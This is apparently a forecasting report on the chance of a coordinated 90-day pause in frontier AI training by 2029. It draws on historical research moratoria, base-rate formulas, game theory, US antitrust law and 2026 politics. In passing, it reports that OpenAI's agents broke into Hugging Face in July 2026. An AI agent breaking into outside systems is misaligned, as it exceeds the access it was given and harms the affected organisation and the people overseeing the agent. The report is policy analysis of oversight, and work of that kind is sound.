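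The US government itself imposed the next pause on 17 October 2014, when it stopped federal funding for some gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. Safety accidents at federal laboratories prompted the decision, according to Chemistry World's *US biomedical agency lifts three-year-old funding freeze on ‘gain-of-function’ studies*. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on 19 December 2017, when a new federal framework for reviewing such projects replaced it. The NIH director, Francis Collins, said the agency had kept assessing and funding some of these experiments throughout the pause, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

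Nuclear testing is the only one of the five cases in which armed rivals paused. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests alone, which put political pressure on Washington, according to the National Security Archive. The American, British and Soviet leaders then agreed to sponsor a conference of experts on how to detect secret tests, and all three countries had stopped testing by November. The US weapons establishment disliked the pause from the beginning, and Time reported that President Eisenhower overruled the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission to extend it in 1959. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*.

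The genome-editing case consists of appeals for restraint. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit agreed that it would be irresponsible to create genetically modified children until the method was known to be safe. Their statement did not stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who edited embryos that had become twin girls by the time the public learned of them in November 2018, according to MIT Technology Review's *CRISPR experts are calling for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019). In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a firmer commitment, asking governments to declare publicly that they would allow no clinical use for about five years, according to Reints (2019), *Scientists Call for an International Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing*. Biologists appear to have been divided over the call, judging by the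 title of Cohen (2019), *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists*.

| Case | Who agreed | Trigger | Commercial stakes | How anyone checked compliance | Duration | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | 11 scientists asked; laboratories worldwide reportedly complied | Easy method for joining DNA | Low at first, then rising | No formal check | 7 months | Guidelines replaced it |
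| Bird flu, 2012 | 39 researchers | Mutant viruses; US request to withhold details | None prominent | Public pledge only | 369 days; 60 planned | Signatories judged its aims met in some countries |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | 1 government | Accidents at federal laboratories | Small; it covered public grants | Government controlled the money | 3 years 2 months | Review framework replaced it |
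| Nuclear tests, 1958 | 3 states | Soviet halt; political pressure | Military rather than commercial | No agreed on-site inspection | 2 years 10 months | Soviet Union resumed |
| Genome editing, 2019 | 18 people called for it; no joint commitment by states | Birth of twins from edited embryos | Some groups wanted to use the technology | Public declarations proposed | 5 years proposed | Counted here as not started |

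The length of some pauses depends on which event counts as the end. Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, dates the recombinant DNA moratorium from 1974 to 1976, presumably because the NIH issued its guidelines in 1976.

All four pauses that began lasted longer than the 90 days in the reference question, and most lasted longer than planned. The flu pause was meant to last 60 days and lasted a year, and the one-year American test suspension lasted almost three. Starting a shared pause therefore looks harder than keeping it going for three months. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a joint pause that collapsed after two weeks would probably not be famous enough to make the list.

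### How closely the cases resemble AI

The nuclear halt resembles an AI slowdown most closely in its politics. A few rivals each feared that the others would gain ground, and powerful organisations inside at least one of them wanted to keep testing. The rivals also disagreed about inspection. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that Soviet leaders feared inspectors would discover how much they had exaggerated their stock of deliverable weapons. An AI company might likewise refuse an inspector who could see how far ahead or behind it was. The Soviet Union stopped first, which lends some support to Geoffrey Irving's argument that one laboratory's halt makes it easier for others to stop.

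It is less clear whether the halt would have met the reference question's requirement of a shared arrangement. Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* describes an agreement among the three countries, but Time called the American part "self-imposed", and Eisenhower extended it on his own authority. A strict judge could count the halt as three parallel pauses. If AI companies stopped in the same informal way, forecasters would argue over whether the requirement had been met, even if the halt lasted almost three years.

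The biology cases are weaker guides because the participants gave up much less by stopping. The 1974 signatories asked scientists to defer two types of experiment and left most of molecular biology alone. According to Grace, they kept the list short partly so that other scientists would accept it. A halt to frontier training would stop the core of an AI developer's business. The biology cases also differ in how the field was funded. The NIH could impose the later guidelines on almost every laboratory because it paid for most of the work, and no single funder has that power over the five companies in the reference question.

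Commercial interests emerged even during the moratorium. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Stanford filed for a patent on the basic recombinant DNA techniques in November 1974, and how Herbert Boyer, one of the moratorium's signatories, went on to commercialise them, which led to the founding of the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco later broke the safety rules from Asilomar in the race to clone the gene for insulin. Berg doubted that the same approach could settle later controversies, in which economic self-interest was often stronger and ethical disagreements were deeper.

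Grace provides some evidence to the contrary. Companies followed the Asilomar guidelines voluntarily, and more rigorously than most universities did. They had more money to spend on safety and strong incentives to comply. But a company can keep working on its product while following safety rules, which it can't do during a pause. Their compliance is therefore better evidence that AI developers would accept common safeguards than that they would jointly pause training.

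The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspected that a voluntary consensus was easier in the 1970s because the field was small. That reasoning favours an AI slowdown, because the reference question covers five companies and needs only three of them to take part, far fewer than the number of laboratories that had to cooperate in 1974. Another motive could carry over to AI, since many accounts of Asilomar hold that the scientists restrained themselves largely to avoid outside regulation.

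How each pause ended also depended on what the participants stood to lose. The recombinant DNA moratorium and the funding freeze ended when officials or scientists had written rules to replace them. The test moratorium ended because one state left and another followed within two weeks. A slowdown among competing AI companies would face the same risk, since each has reason to resume as soon as it sees a rival do so.

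### Proposals that never began

The table above is a seriously flawed source of base rates because of selection bias, which arises when a case's outcome affects whether it enters the sample. Four of the table's five cases started, although such pauses are rare. Grady calls suspensions of biomedical research "almost unheard of" and names only the 1974 moratorium as an American precedent for the flu pause. Historians write about moratoria that happened, and people who list cases from memory will miss proposals that everyone ignored, because those leave few records. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* shows how much the count depends on memory. Its author began with only one example in mind of scientists calling for a moratorium until they could meet to discuss the issues, and ended with at least two and several other contenders.

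A search does find failed proposals. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records two from 1960, while the informal test moratorium was still in force. In February the United States proposed a treaty that would begin with a ban on tests in the atmosphere, and the Soviet Union refused. In March the Soviet Union called for a voluntary moratorium on all major tests, and the Western powers refused because the proposal lacked adequate means of detection. The 2023 open letter on AI, which went unheeded, is another failed proposal.

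Adding these cases lowers the share of proposals that led to a pause. The counts below are illustrations.

| Cases counted | Pauses that began | Proposals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four famous pauses | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| The same, plus the 2019 genome-editing call | 4 | 5 | 80% |
| The same, plus the two proposals of 1960 and the 2023 AI letter | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| The same, without the funding freeze, which one government decided alone | 3 | 7 | 43% |
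| Only cases in which rivals had much to lose | 1 | 4 | 25% |

The last row contains the 1958 test moratorium, the two proposals of 1960 and the AI letter. It is the most relevant row, but four cases with one success are too few to estimate a precise rate.

Even these shares are probably too high, because the search was short. If a thorough search found another 23 proposals that nobody took up, the fourth row would become 3 out of 30, or 10%. The shares also depend on what counts as one proposal. The Soviet Union had called for a test ban since the mid-1950s, so the nuclear record is several failures and one success if each call counts separately, or a single success that took several years if they all count as one campaign.

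A smaller bias runs in the other direction, because people sometimes hold back without telling anyone. Berg's decision to drop his experiment became widely known, but another scientist might have kept such a decision private. But a hidden pause by one laboratory would have little bearing on the reference question, since three companies could hardly share an arrangement for 90 days without leaving documents.

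A forecast for a fixed period also depends on how many proposals are made, not just on each one's chance of success. If a serious proposal for an AI slowdown is made once a year and each has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds in the 2.59 years from 1 June 2026 to 1 January 2029 is 1 − 0.9^2.59, or about 24%. With a 5% chance per proposal, it is about 12%. This assumes that the attempts are independent, but one failure can make the next more likely if the companies all refused for the same reason.

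### Estimating from an empty record

Another method uses only how long AI development has gone on without a coordinated slowdown, not historical analogies. The longer that period, the more strongly it suggests that such slowdowns are rare.

Suppose coordinated slowdowns occur at random at an average rate of λ per year. The chance of seeing none in *t* years is then e^(−λt). Nobody knows λ, so the calculation needs a prior, which is a spread of belief over the possible rates before looking at the record. A uniform prior treats all rates as equally plausible. After *t* years with no event, belief about λ has the density t·e^(−λt), which is highest at low rates. Averaging over it gives the chance of another *T* years with no event:

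∫₀^∞ e^(−λT) · t·e^(−λt) dλ = t/(t + T).

The chance of at least one event is therefore T/(t + T). The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, weights each rate λ by 1/√λ, which gives low rates more weight. With this prior, that chance is 1 − √(t/(t + T)).

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, recommend a formula equivalent to the first of these. They wanted to fix Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next trial at (S + 1)/(N + 2) after S successes in N trials. The rule works badly when there are no natural trials. In their example, a region has had no earthquake for ten years, and the rule is used to find the chance that the next decade will be quiet too. That chance is 2/3 if a trial is a decade and 11/21 if a trial is a year. As the trials get shorter, it approaches 1/2, which t/(t + T) gives directly when *t* and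 *T* are equal.

For the reference question, *T* is 2.59 years. The length of the empty record, *t*, depends on when the record starts, and at least two dates can be argued for. Starting on 22 March 2023, the date of the open letter, makes *t* 3.19 years. Starting at the beginning of 2012, the year a neural network's win in an image-recognition contest set off the current period of AI research, makes *t* 14.41 years.

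| Start of the record | Years with no slowdown | Chance with uniform prior | Chance with Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 3.19 | 2.59/5.78 = 45% | 1 − √(3.19/5.78) = 26% |
| January 2012 | 14.41 | 2.59/17.00 = 15% | 1 − √(14.41/17.00) = 8% |

Counting only to 3 October 2028, the last day a full 90-day pause could begin and still finish in time, shortens *T* to 2.34 years. This lowers the four figures to 42%, 24%, 14% and 7%, a much smaller effect than changing the start date or the prior.

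The argument for starting the count in 2023 is that hardly anyone had asked developers to stop before then. Years without a proposal are weak evidence of how companies respond to one, and counting from 2012 treats eleven such years as refusals. The argument against is that the record since 2023 is too short. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula gives too high a probability when the record is short and there is already reason to expect a long wait. For example, on 1 June 2023, ten weeks after the letter, it would have given an implausibly high chance of a coordinated slowdown within the next 2.59 years: 93% with the uniform prior and 74% with the Jeffreys prior.

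The choice of prior has such a large effect because the record contains no events. Both formulas have the form 1 − (t/(t + T))^k, where *k* works like the number of imaginary events added to the record. It is 1 for the uniform prior and 1/2 for the Jeffreys prior. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* gives the matching half-event formula for coin flips. Sevilla and Erdil also tried a prior that adds no imaginary events, but with an empty record it implied that the event would never happen, which they called absurd. The estimate therefore comes entirely from the imaginary event, and the real record only determines how quickly that event's influence fades.

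*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends using comparable cases or common sense to choose a lower starting probability. The historical moratoria provide comparable cases. Let *b* be the average number of years between voluntary pauses in a comparable field. A prior with an average rate of 1/b has the same effect as adding *b* years without a pause to the record, so the chance becomes T/(b + t + T). By Grady's account, American biomedical researchers went about 37.5 years between one voluntary suspension and the next, from July 1974 to January 2012. Using that interval for *b* and starting the record in March 2023 gives a chance of 2.59/43.28, or about 6%. If AI developers are twice as likely to pause together as biomedical researchers were, the chance is about 11%, and if they are half as likely, it is about 3%. These figures are also illustrations. Their starting point is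 observed rather than arbitrary, but it depends on a single interval in one country.

The simple formulas also ignore how much the event requires. As of 1 June 2026, there had apparently been neither a safety pause by one frontier developer nor a shared slowdown by three, so the formulas give both the same probability. The shared slowdown should be less likely, because one that satisfied the reference question would almost always include a pause or limit by a single company, while one company can pause without the others. The Kalshi contract on a pause by any one of four companies is a rough check. For the 0.58 years it had left in early June, the formulas give 15% and 8% counting from March 2023, close to its prices of 10% and 13%. Those prices are weak evidence because trading is thin, but the match suggests that the 2023 figures are reasonable for a pause by one company. They are probably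 too high for the reference question.

A forecaster has no good reason to average the four figures in the table, which gives about 24%, because all four describe the same absence of events. Their range, from 8% to 45%, comes entirely from the choice of start date and prior. Because the reference question is demanding and pausing was easier in the biology cases than it would be in AI, a starting figure between about 3% and 15% is easier to defend than a higher one. The formulas are more useful for checking extremely confident forecasts. A record with no such events would have to cover about 256 years to bring the chance below 1% with the uniform prior, or about 128 years with the Jeffreys prior. To justify a chance below 1%, a forecaster therefore needs an argument about what companies and governments want or are able to do, since the lack of a precedent is not enough. Putting the chance above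 50% would require evidence that they have begun to prepare for a coordinated slowdown.

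## The chance that companies agree among themselves

An agreement among companies doesn't need a law or treaty, so it could come sooner than a slowdown by either of the other routes. Geoffrey Irving, now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, told 80,000 Hours in August 2026 that fewer than ten people, including the heads of the laboratories and a couple of national leaders, could bring about a slowdown if they all agreed. A group that small could easily meet, but whether its members would agree depends largely on what each company could gain by carrying on while the others stopped.

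### When stopping pays

Suppose two equally advanced companies, A and B, each decide whether to stop frontier training or continue. Their payoffs depend on three quantities, in invented units:

- *g*, what a company gains by continuing while its rival stops, here 4
- *L*, what a company loses by stopping while its rival continues, here 8
- *d*, the damage each company expects to suffer, on average, from each training programme that continues, its own or its rival's, here 2 to begin with.

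If both continue, neither pulls ahead, and each suffers the expected damage from two programmes. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |
| **A continues** | 2, −10 | −4, −4 |

A does better by continuing whether B stops (2 against 0) or continues (−4 against −10). The same is true for B, so both continue and get −4, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both stopped. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* defines a prisoner's dilemma by these two features, a dominant choice and a result both players dislike. A promise to stop is worth little here because each company gains 2 by breaking it, so an agreement would need a penalty larger than 2.

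Once the expected damage *d* is larger than *g*, a company would rather stop if its rival stops. Once *d* is larger than *L*, it would rather stop whatever its rival does.

| Expected damage *d* | A's payoff if B stops: stop / continue | A's payoff if B continues: stop / continue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 / 2 | −10 / −4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 6 | 0 / −2 | −14 / −12 | Assurance game |
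| 10 | 0 / −6 | −18 / −20 | Stopping always pays |

In an assurance game, each company would stop if it were sure its rival would too. It should stop if it puts the chance that its rival will stop above (*L* − *d*)/(*L* − *g*). This threshold is 75% when *d* is 5, 50% when *d* is 6 and 25% when *d* is 7, so companies need less proof that the other will stop as they become more frightened. Anthropic described preferences of this kind in June 2026, when it said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Reliable inspection could be enough to sustain an agreement between companies with such preferences.

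These results assume that falling behind hurts a company more than pulling ahead helps it. If pulling ahead helps more than falling behind hurts, the middle range becomes a game of chicken, in which each company wants the other to be the one that stops. The damage in the table includes only what a company expects to suffer itself. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people, so companies can be in a prisoner's dilemma even when the public would clearly be better off if they all stopped. Two companies can also disagree about *d* after looking at the same incident.

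### Whether one laboratory can stop alone

The prevailing view in the industry is that no company can slow down alone. According to Axios, the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason. Anthropic has argued that if one laboratory paused alone, another would take the lead, and the world might be less safe if the new leader were less careful. Each company may think it is more careful than its rivals, so each can believe this argument.

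Irving disagrees. In remarks that thezvi quotes, he said the situation was too dangerous for anyone at a frontier laboratory to rationally do capabilities research at that moment. In the table's terms, he thinks *d* is already larger than *L*. He would prefer industry coordination, and federal law or a treaty even more, but doubts there is time. He also thinks one company's halt makes it easier for others to stop.

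This second claim can hold even if the danger is only large enough for an assurance game. With *d* at 6, both companies get −12 if they continue. If A stops publicly and B follows, both get 0. If B doesn't follow, A gets −14. A is risking 2 units to gain 12, so it should go first if it thinks the chance that B will follow is more than one in seven. In a prisoner's dilemma, B would take the lead instead of following. Irving has found little interest in this argument among laboratory chiefs, who he says "only want to do the non-unilateral things" (80000_Hours, 2026, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*).

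Zvi Mowshowitz, whose blog quotes Irving, accepts that at some point the danger of continuing outweighs the harm of stopping. In August he didn't think that point had come, though he found it much more arguable than before. He would not have been willing to help restart capabilities work at OpenAI without much stronger assurances than the company had given in public. He disagrees with Irving about how dangerous the situation is, so another bad incident could end their disagreement.

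The events of August fit Irving's view only loosely. Anthropic stopped some training after OpenAI did, but it had breaches of its own to deal with, and the other three companies in the reference question do not appear to have followed.

### Rivals, leads and money

The reference question requires three of the five companies to join, but a company may refuse unless nearly all the others do. If each company independently has a 70% chance of accepting a set of terms, there is an 84% chance that at least three accept and a 17% chance that all five do. Meta currently looks like the hardest to recruit. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not endorse the September calls for a slowdown and argued that laboratories already have good reason to fix their models, because customers won't buy a dangerous product.

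The companies also have different leads to protect. In Gan's model, a 90-day pause shortens a company's lead by up to 90 days. A leader whose nearest rival is two months behind and outside the agreement could lose first place. A company further back has less to lose, and would benefit from a rule that applied only above a capability level it had not yet reached.

Investors are another obstacle. Roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios. The executives who called for slower development in September insisted that they did not mean a halt. Even so, on the first trading day afterward, shares in SoftBank, a major OpenAI investor, fell 13.2%, and those of the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Samsung fell 5.3% and 3.7%, ynet reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not go public in 2026, and that a private company could make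 decisions that did not serve its shareholders. That freedom may not last, since both OpenAI and Anthropic filed confidentially to go public that summer.

Open-weight models limit how long a pause can last. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone can run or modify it and nobody can recall it. Many of the strongest come from Chinese developers, who would not be bound by an agreement among five American companies. If the best open-weight model is six months behind the signatories' best models, a six-month pause could use up their whole lead.

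### What competitors may not agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, which means that no justification can save them. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output. A joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because rivals would be promising not to develop or release products, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

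Courts might not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. A company that lost such a case could owe three times the damage it had caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to. Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the prospect of antitrust scrutiny alone may deter useful cooperation.

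Other lawyers are less worried. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the long run. He thinks the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows restrictions that a legitimate joint project needs, would protect them. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. But much of this confidence is about sharing information. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points to a 2014 federal policy statement under which companies may usually exchange technical details of cyber threats, but considers discussions of release timing, training investment or the pace of development much riskier.

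The way companies describe an agreement could matter too. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that laboratories had limited their options by talking about a slowdown, when they could have talked about developing common safety protocols, with slower releases as a side effect. A coordinated slowdown might therefore first appear as a testing standard, and whoever settles the reference question would have to decide whether it slowed training. A standard can also create legal risk if companies agree not to exceed it. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

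Altman said in September that companies did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption, although they would need Washington's help to coordinate internationally. This is sound advice for steps a company takes alone, such as preparing a safety case (a written argument that a training run is safe enough to begin). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety, and said OpenAI had been doing so with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought some of these conversations would need a "narrow waiver" from the government.

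A company can lawfully slow down alone because it has made no agreement with its rivals, but without an agreement its slowdown would not count towards the reference question. Common triggers, a duty to notify rivals, inspection and penalties would make a joint pause work, but Felstead points out that they would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement. Companies would therefore face more legal risk if they made their arrangement clearer to forecasters.

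On 18 September 2026, four paying users filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They allege that the companies agreed on a slowdown that made subscriptions less valuable. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for regulation. In November, a judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case, according to Mathur-Ashton's *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (2026). The ruling did not establish that any agreement existed.

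### Guidance, waivers and section 708

Companies have had no general federal guidance on working with competitors since December 2024, when the Biden administration withdrew guidelines from 2000. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began consulting on a replacement in February 2026 but had issued none by July, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

Officials responded coolly to the September calls for a slowdown. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption set off "all of my alarm bells". Two days later Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, said the government was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He offered any laboratory a meeting, but none had asked for one, Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos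 riesgos de la IA* reported. By 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that lawmakers and smaller AI companies questioned the idea because it could strengthen the largest firms.

No waiver or guidance on joint pacing appears to have followed by early December. In mid-November, most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and several still hoped for guidance. The Justice Department published a memo on AI on 3 December, but *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes it as advice on how a company should police its own systems.

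A company could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a planned arrangement. Just Security warns that getting one often takes months. A favourable letter might persuade a court, but it would not stop customers from suing.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the model for Samuel Hammond's proposal, offers stronger protection. It allows voluntary agreements that would normally breach antitrust law, as the Mercatus Center explains. The president must first find a possible threat to national defence or preparedness. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chairman, must then find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Companies that act within an approved agreement have a defence even against private suits.

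Hammond chose this model because he expects companies to automate AI research fully before Congress could pass anything more ambitious. In the plan that thezvi quotes, the consortium would also share safety practices under narrow antitrust exemptions, and its independent body would test models, collect incident reports and monitor how companies use unreleased models. The plan leaves China for later. Its main weakness is that it depends on officials who have shown little enthusiasm for an exemption, including Ferguson, whom the attorney general would have to consult. A section 708 agreement fits both the company and government routes, so a forecaster could count it twice. The estimate below counts it only as a company agreement.

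### Designs for an agreement

The most detailed design dates from 2023, when Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that a failed safety test should trigger a joint pause:

1. Developers or outside testers check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, delays scheduled runs and holds back similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
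3. Other developers learn of the failure from the company, a public notice or a shared auditor, and pause work on similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, protects it from theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. The companies resume only when they have met set safety thresholds.

The proposal did not specify how dangerous a model must be to fail or how alike two models must be to count as similar, so companies could sign it and then argue over every trigger. OpenAI roughly followed the first, second, fourth and fifth steps when it handled Astra in August 2026. The third step, a pause by other developers, did not happen because no agreement required it.

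Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme. The antitrust assessments in the table below are Felstead's, and the last column applies the reference question to a 90-day pause by three of the five companies.

| Version | Antitrust risk | Would it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because the companies agree nothing | No |
| Companies promise one another to pause | High; a court could treat it as an illegal limit on output | Yes |
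| Each company signs with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Lower, but one company's failure still restricts another's output | Yes |
| A law requires tests and pauses | Largely disappears | Yes, by the government route |

The shared auditor looks like the most promising way for companies to agree among themselves. It would need contracts that let the auditor warn every client when one client's model fails, and those contracts would be good evidence for settling a forecast.

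The AI Futures Project's 2026 options for American developers mostly limit how companies work, so they don't depend on a failed test to take effect. The first option is a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their computing power to serve customers. People would get more use of today's models while they waited for better ones, which might help the companies answer the accusation that they had restricted output.

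An agreement to reserve minimum shares of computing for other work would slow capability research without stopping it. The shares in the group's example leave 5% for capability research. If the usual share is one half, Gan's equation gives a research speed of √(0.05/0.5), or about 32% of normal. But computing power in that model doubles every six months, so research would return to its original speed in about 20 months unless the agreement kept lowering the 5%.

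A rule that AI research may use only models at least nine months old would have little effect while people do most of the research. It would matter more as models did more of the work, which is when many supporters of pacing most want to slow progress. An inspector would have to check which models researchers were actually using, both directly and through automated tools.

A cap on existential risk is the hardest to negotiate, because the companies would have to accept someone's estimate of the danger. If the cap were 1% a month per company, as in the example, one company at the cap would run a risk of about 11% over a year, and five would together run a risk of about 45% if their risks were independent. Mowshowitz is still most interested in this option, in the form of required safety cases. He would also consider adding a minimum share for safety research, though it is hard to define what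 counts as safety research.

### An estimate and the signs that would change it

The chance of this route succeeding can be split into steps. The figures below are illustrations and use only what was known on 1 June 2026:

- 30% that at least three of the five companies come to want a joint slowdown
- 25% that they then find legal protection or decide to accept the legal risk
- 40% that they then agree on terms and inspection and start by 3 October 2028
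- 80% that the slowdown then lasts 90 days.

The first figure is low because no frontier developer had stopped training in response to the 2023 letter, and the second is low because the government had withdrawn its guidelines on working with competitors and not replaced them. The third reflects the lack of any established way for companies to check one another's training. The last is high because all four historical pauses that began lasted more than 90 days. These figures exclude the September calls for a slowdown, the officials' response and the subscribers' suit, so a forecaster can add them as new evidence without counting them twice.

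Multiplying the four figures gives 2.4%. This is probably a little low, because a serious incident could raise several of the figures at once. A range of 2% to 5% seems reasonable. If officials clearly allowed pacing agreements, raising the second figure to 75%, the result would triple to about 7%. Legal news therefore matters more to this forecast than another statement of support from an executive.

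| What to watch | Slowdown more likely | Slowdown less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | Guidance or a review letter that covers the pace of training; a finding under section 708 | Guidance that allows only the sharing of threat information |
| Courts | Early dismissal of the subscribers' suit | A ruling that joint pacing would be illegal *per se* |
| Contracts | Three companies hire one auditor and let it warn the others | Separate auditors who may not share findings |
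| Investors | Share prospectuses that warn of joint pauses | Prospectuses that promise faster model releases |
| Competitors | Meta accepts common terms | An open-weight model catches up with the leaders |

The companies behind all five developers in the reference question are among the signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact of 29 September 2026. They agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards, with no formal enforcement, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The main commitments concern internal controls and audits, and none limits the pace of training. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January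 2027. These steps require much less of the companies than a joint pause would, so meeting the deadlines would be only weak evidence of a coming slowdown, while missing them would be stronger evidence against one.

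## The chance that governments impose or negotiate a slowdown

A government can order companies to stop, which would spare them both the antitrust risk and the fear that a rival will carry on. American companies own all five developers in the reference question, so the US government could cause a "yes" resolution on its own, through a law or a presidential order. It could also slow the companies down under an agreement with China. An agreement would be harder to reach, but it would address the common objection that an American slowdown would give China the lead.

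### From possible controls to no brakes

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of frontier models. His advisers had fought over it, and he had pulled it at the last minute a week earlier. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and two other senior officials revived the order, while David Sacks, a technology adviser, had led the attempts to block it.

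In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Trump suggested further controls on AI development, Semafor reported. By mid-September he had turned against the idea. When executives called for slower progress, he blamed negative forces for spreading scenarios that he said would not happen, according to ynet. Sacks told the companies that if they meant it, they should slow down without asking permission. Late in the month Trump said the country would not be putting on the brakes. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* quotes a post he wrote after the November elections, saying he was "100% in favor" of superintelligence, his administration's name for AI. At a summit in China that month, he still conceded that the technology had "some bad elements" and needed watching.

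Trump's openness to controls lasted less than two months, so his September refusal may not last either, especially if a worse incident occurs. His actions are a better guide than his statements. The June order was voluntary, and that summer's export controls kept finished models from users but did not restrict training.

The White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary. If the signatories later added a limit on training, it would be an agreement among companies and carry the legal risk of one. The accord is mild evidence against a binding order, because the administration chose it after a summer of incidents instead of asking Congress for enforceable rules.

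### What Congress could pass

None of the main federal proposals of 2026 directly limits training. Only the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June, might do so in practice. It would require frontier developers to hire licensed auditors to judge whether their precautions were good enough to prevent a catastrophe. An aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would oblige companies to do whatever the auditors thought necessary. An auditor could then, in principle, insist that training stop. In return, the draft would block state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats signalled strong opposition, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical. Obernolte and Trahan later introduced another bill, the FRONTIER Act.

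Other members of Congress want a "kill switch". Under one bipartisan bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* lists several related bills. On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy tried to pass one by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Rand Paul blocked it, arguing that an open-ended rule could reach search engines and medical software (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Kennedy's bill could still pass by an ordinary vote.

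| Proposal | What it would require | Could it hold back training? |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Regular audits by licensed private auditors | Only if the auditors' demands were binding |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Developers able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems; emergency shutdown orders | Possibly, but an order might reach only one company |
| Stop Rogue AI Act, September | Federal standards for controlling AI agents | No |
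| AI Emergency Button Act, September | A kill switch that companies control themselves | Only if a company chose to use it |
| Senator Maria Cantwell's framework | Enforceable safety standards, audits before release, incident reports | Not directly |

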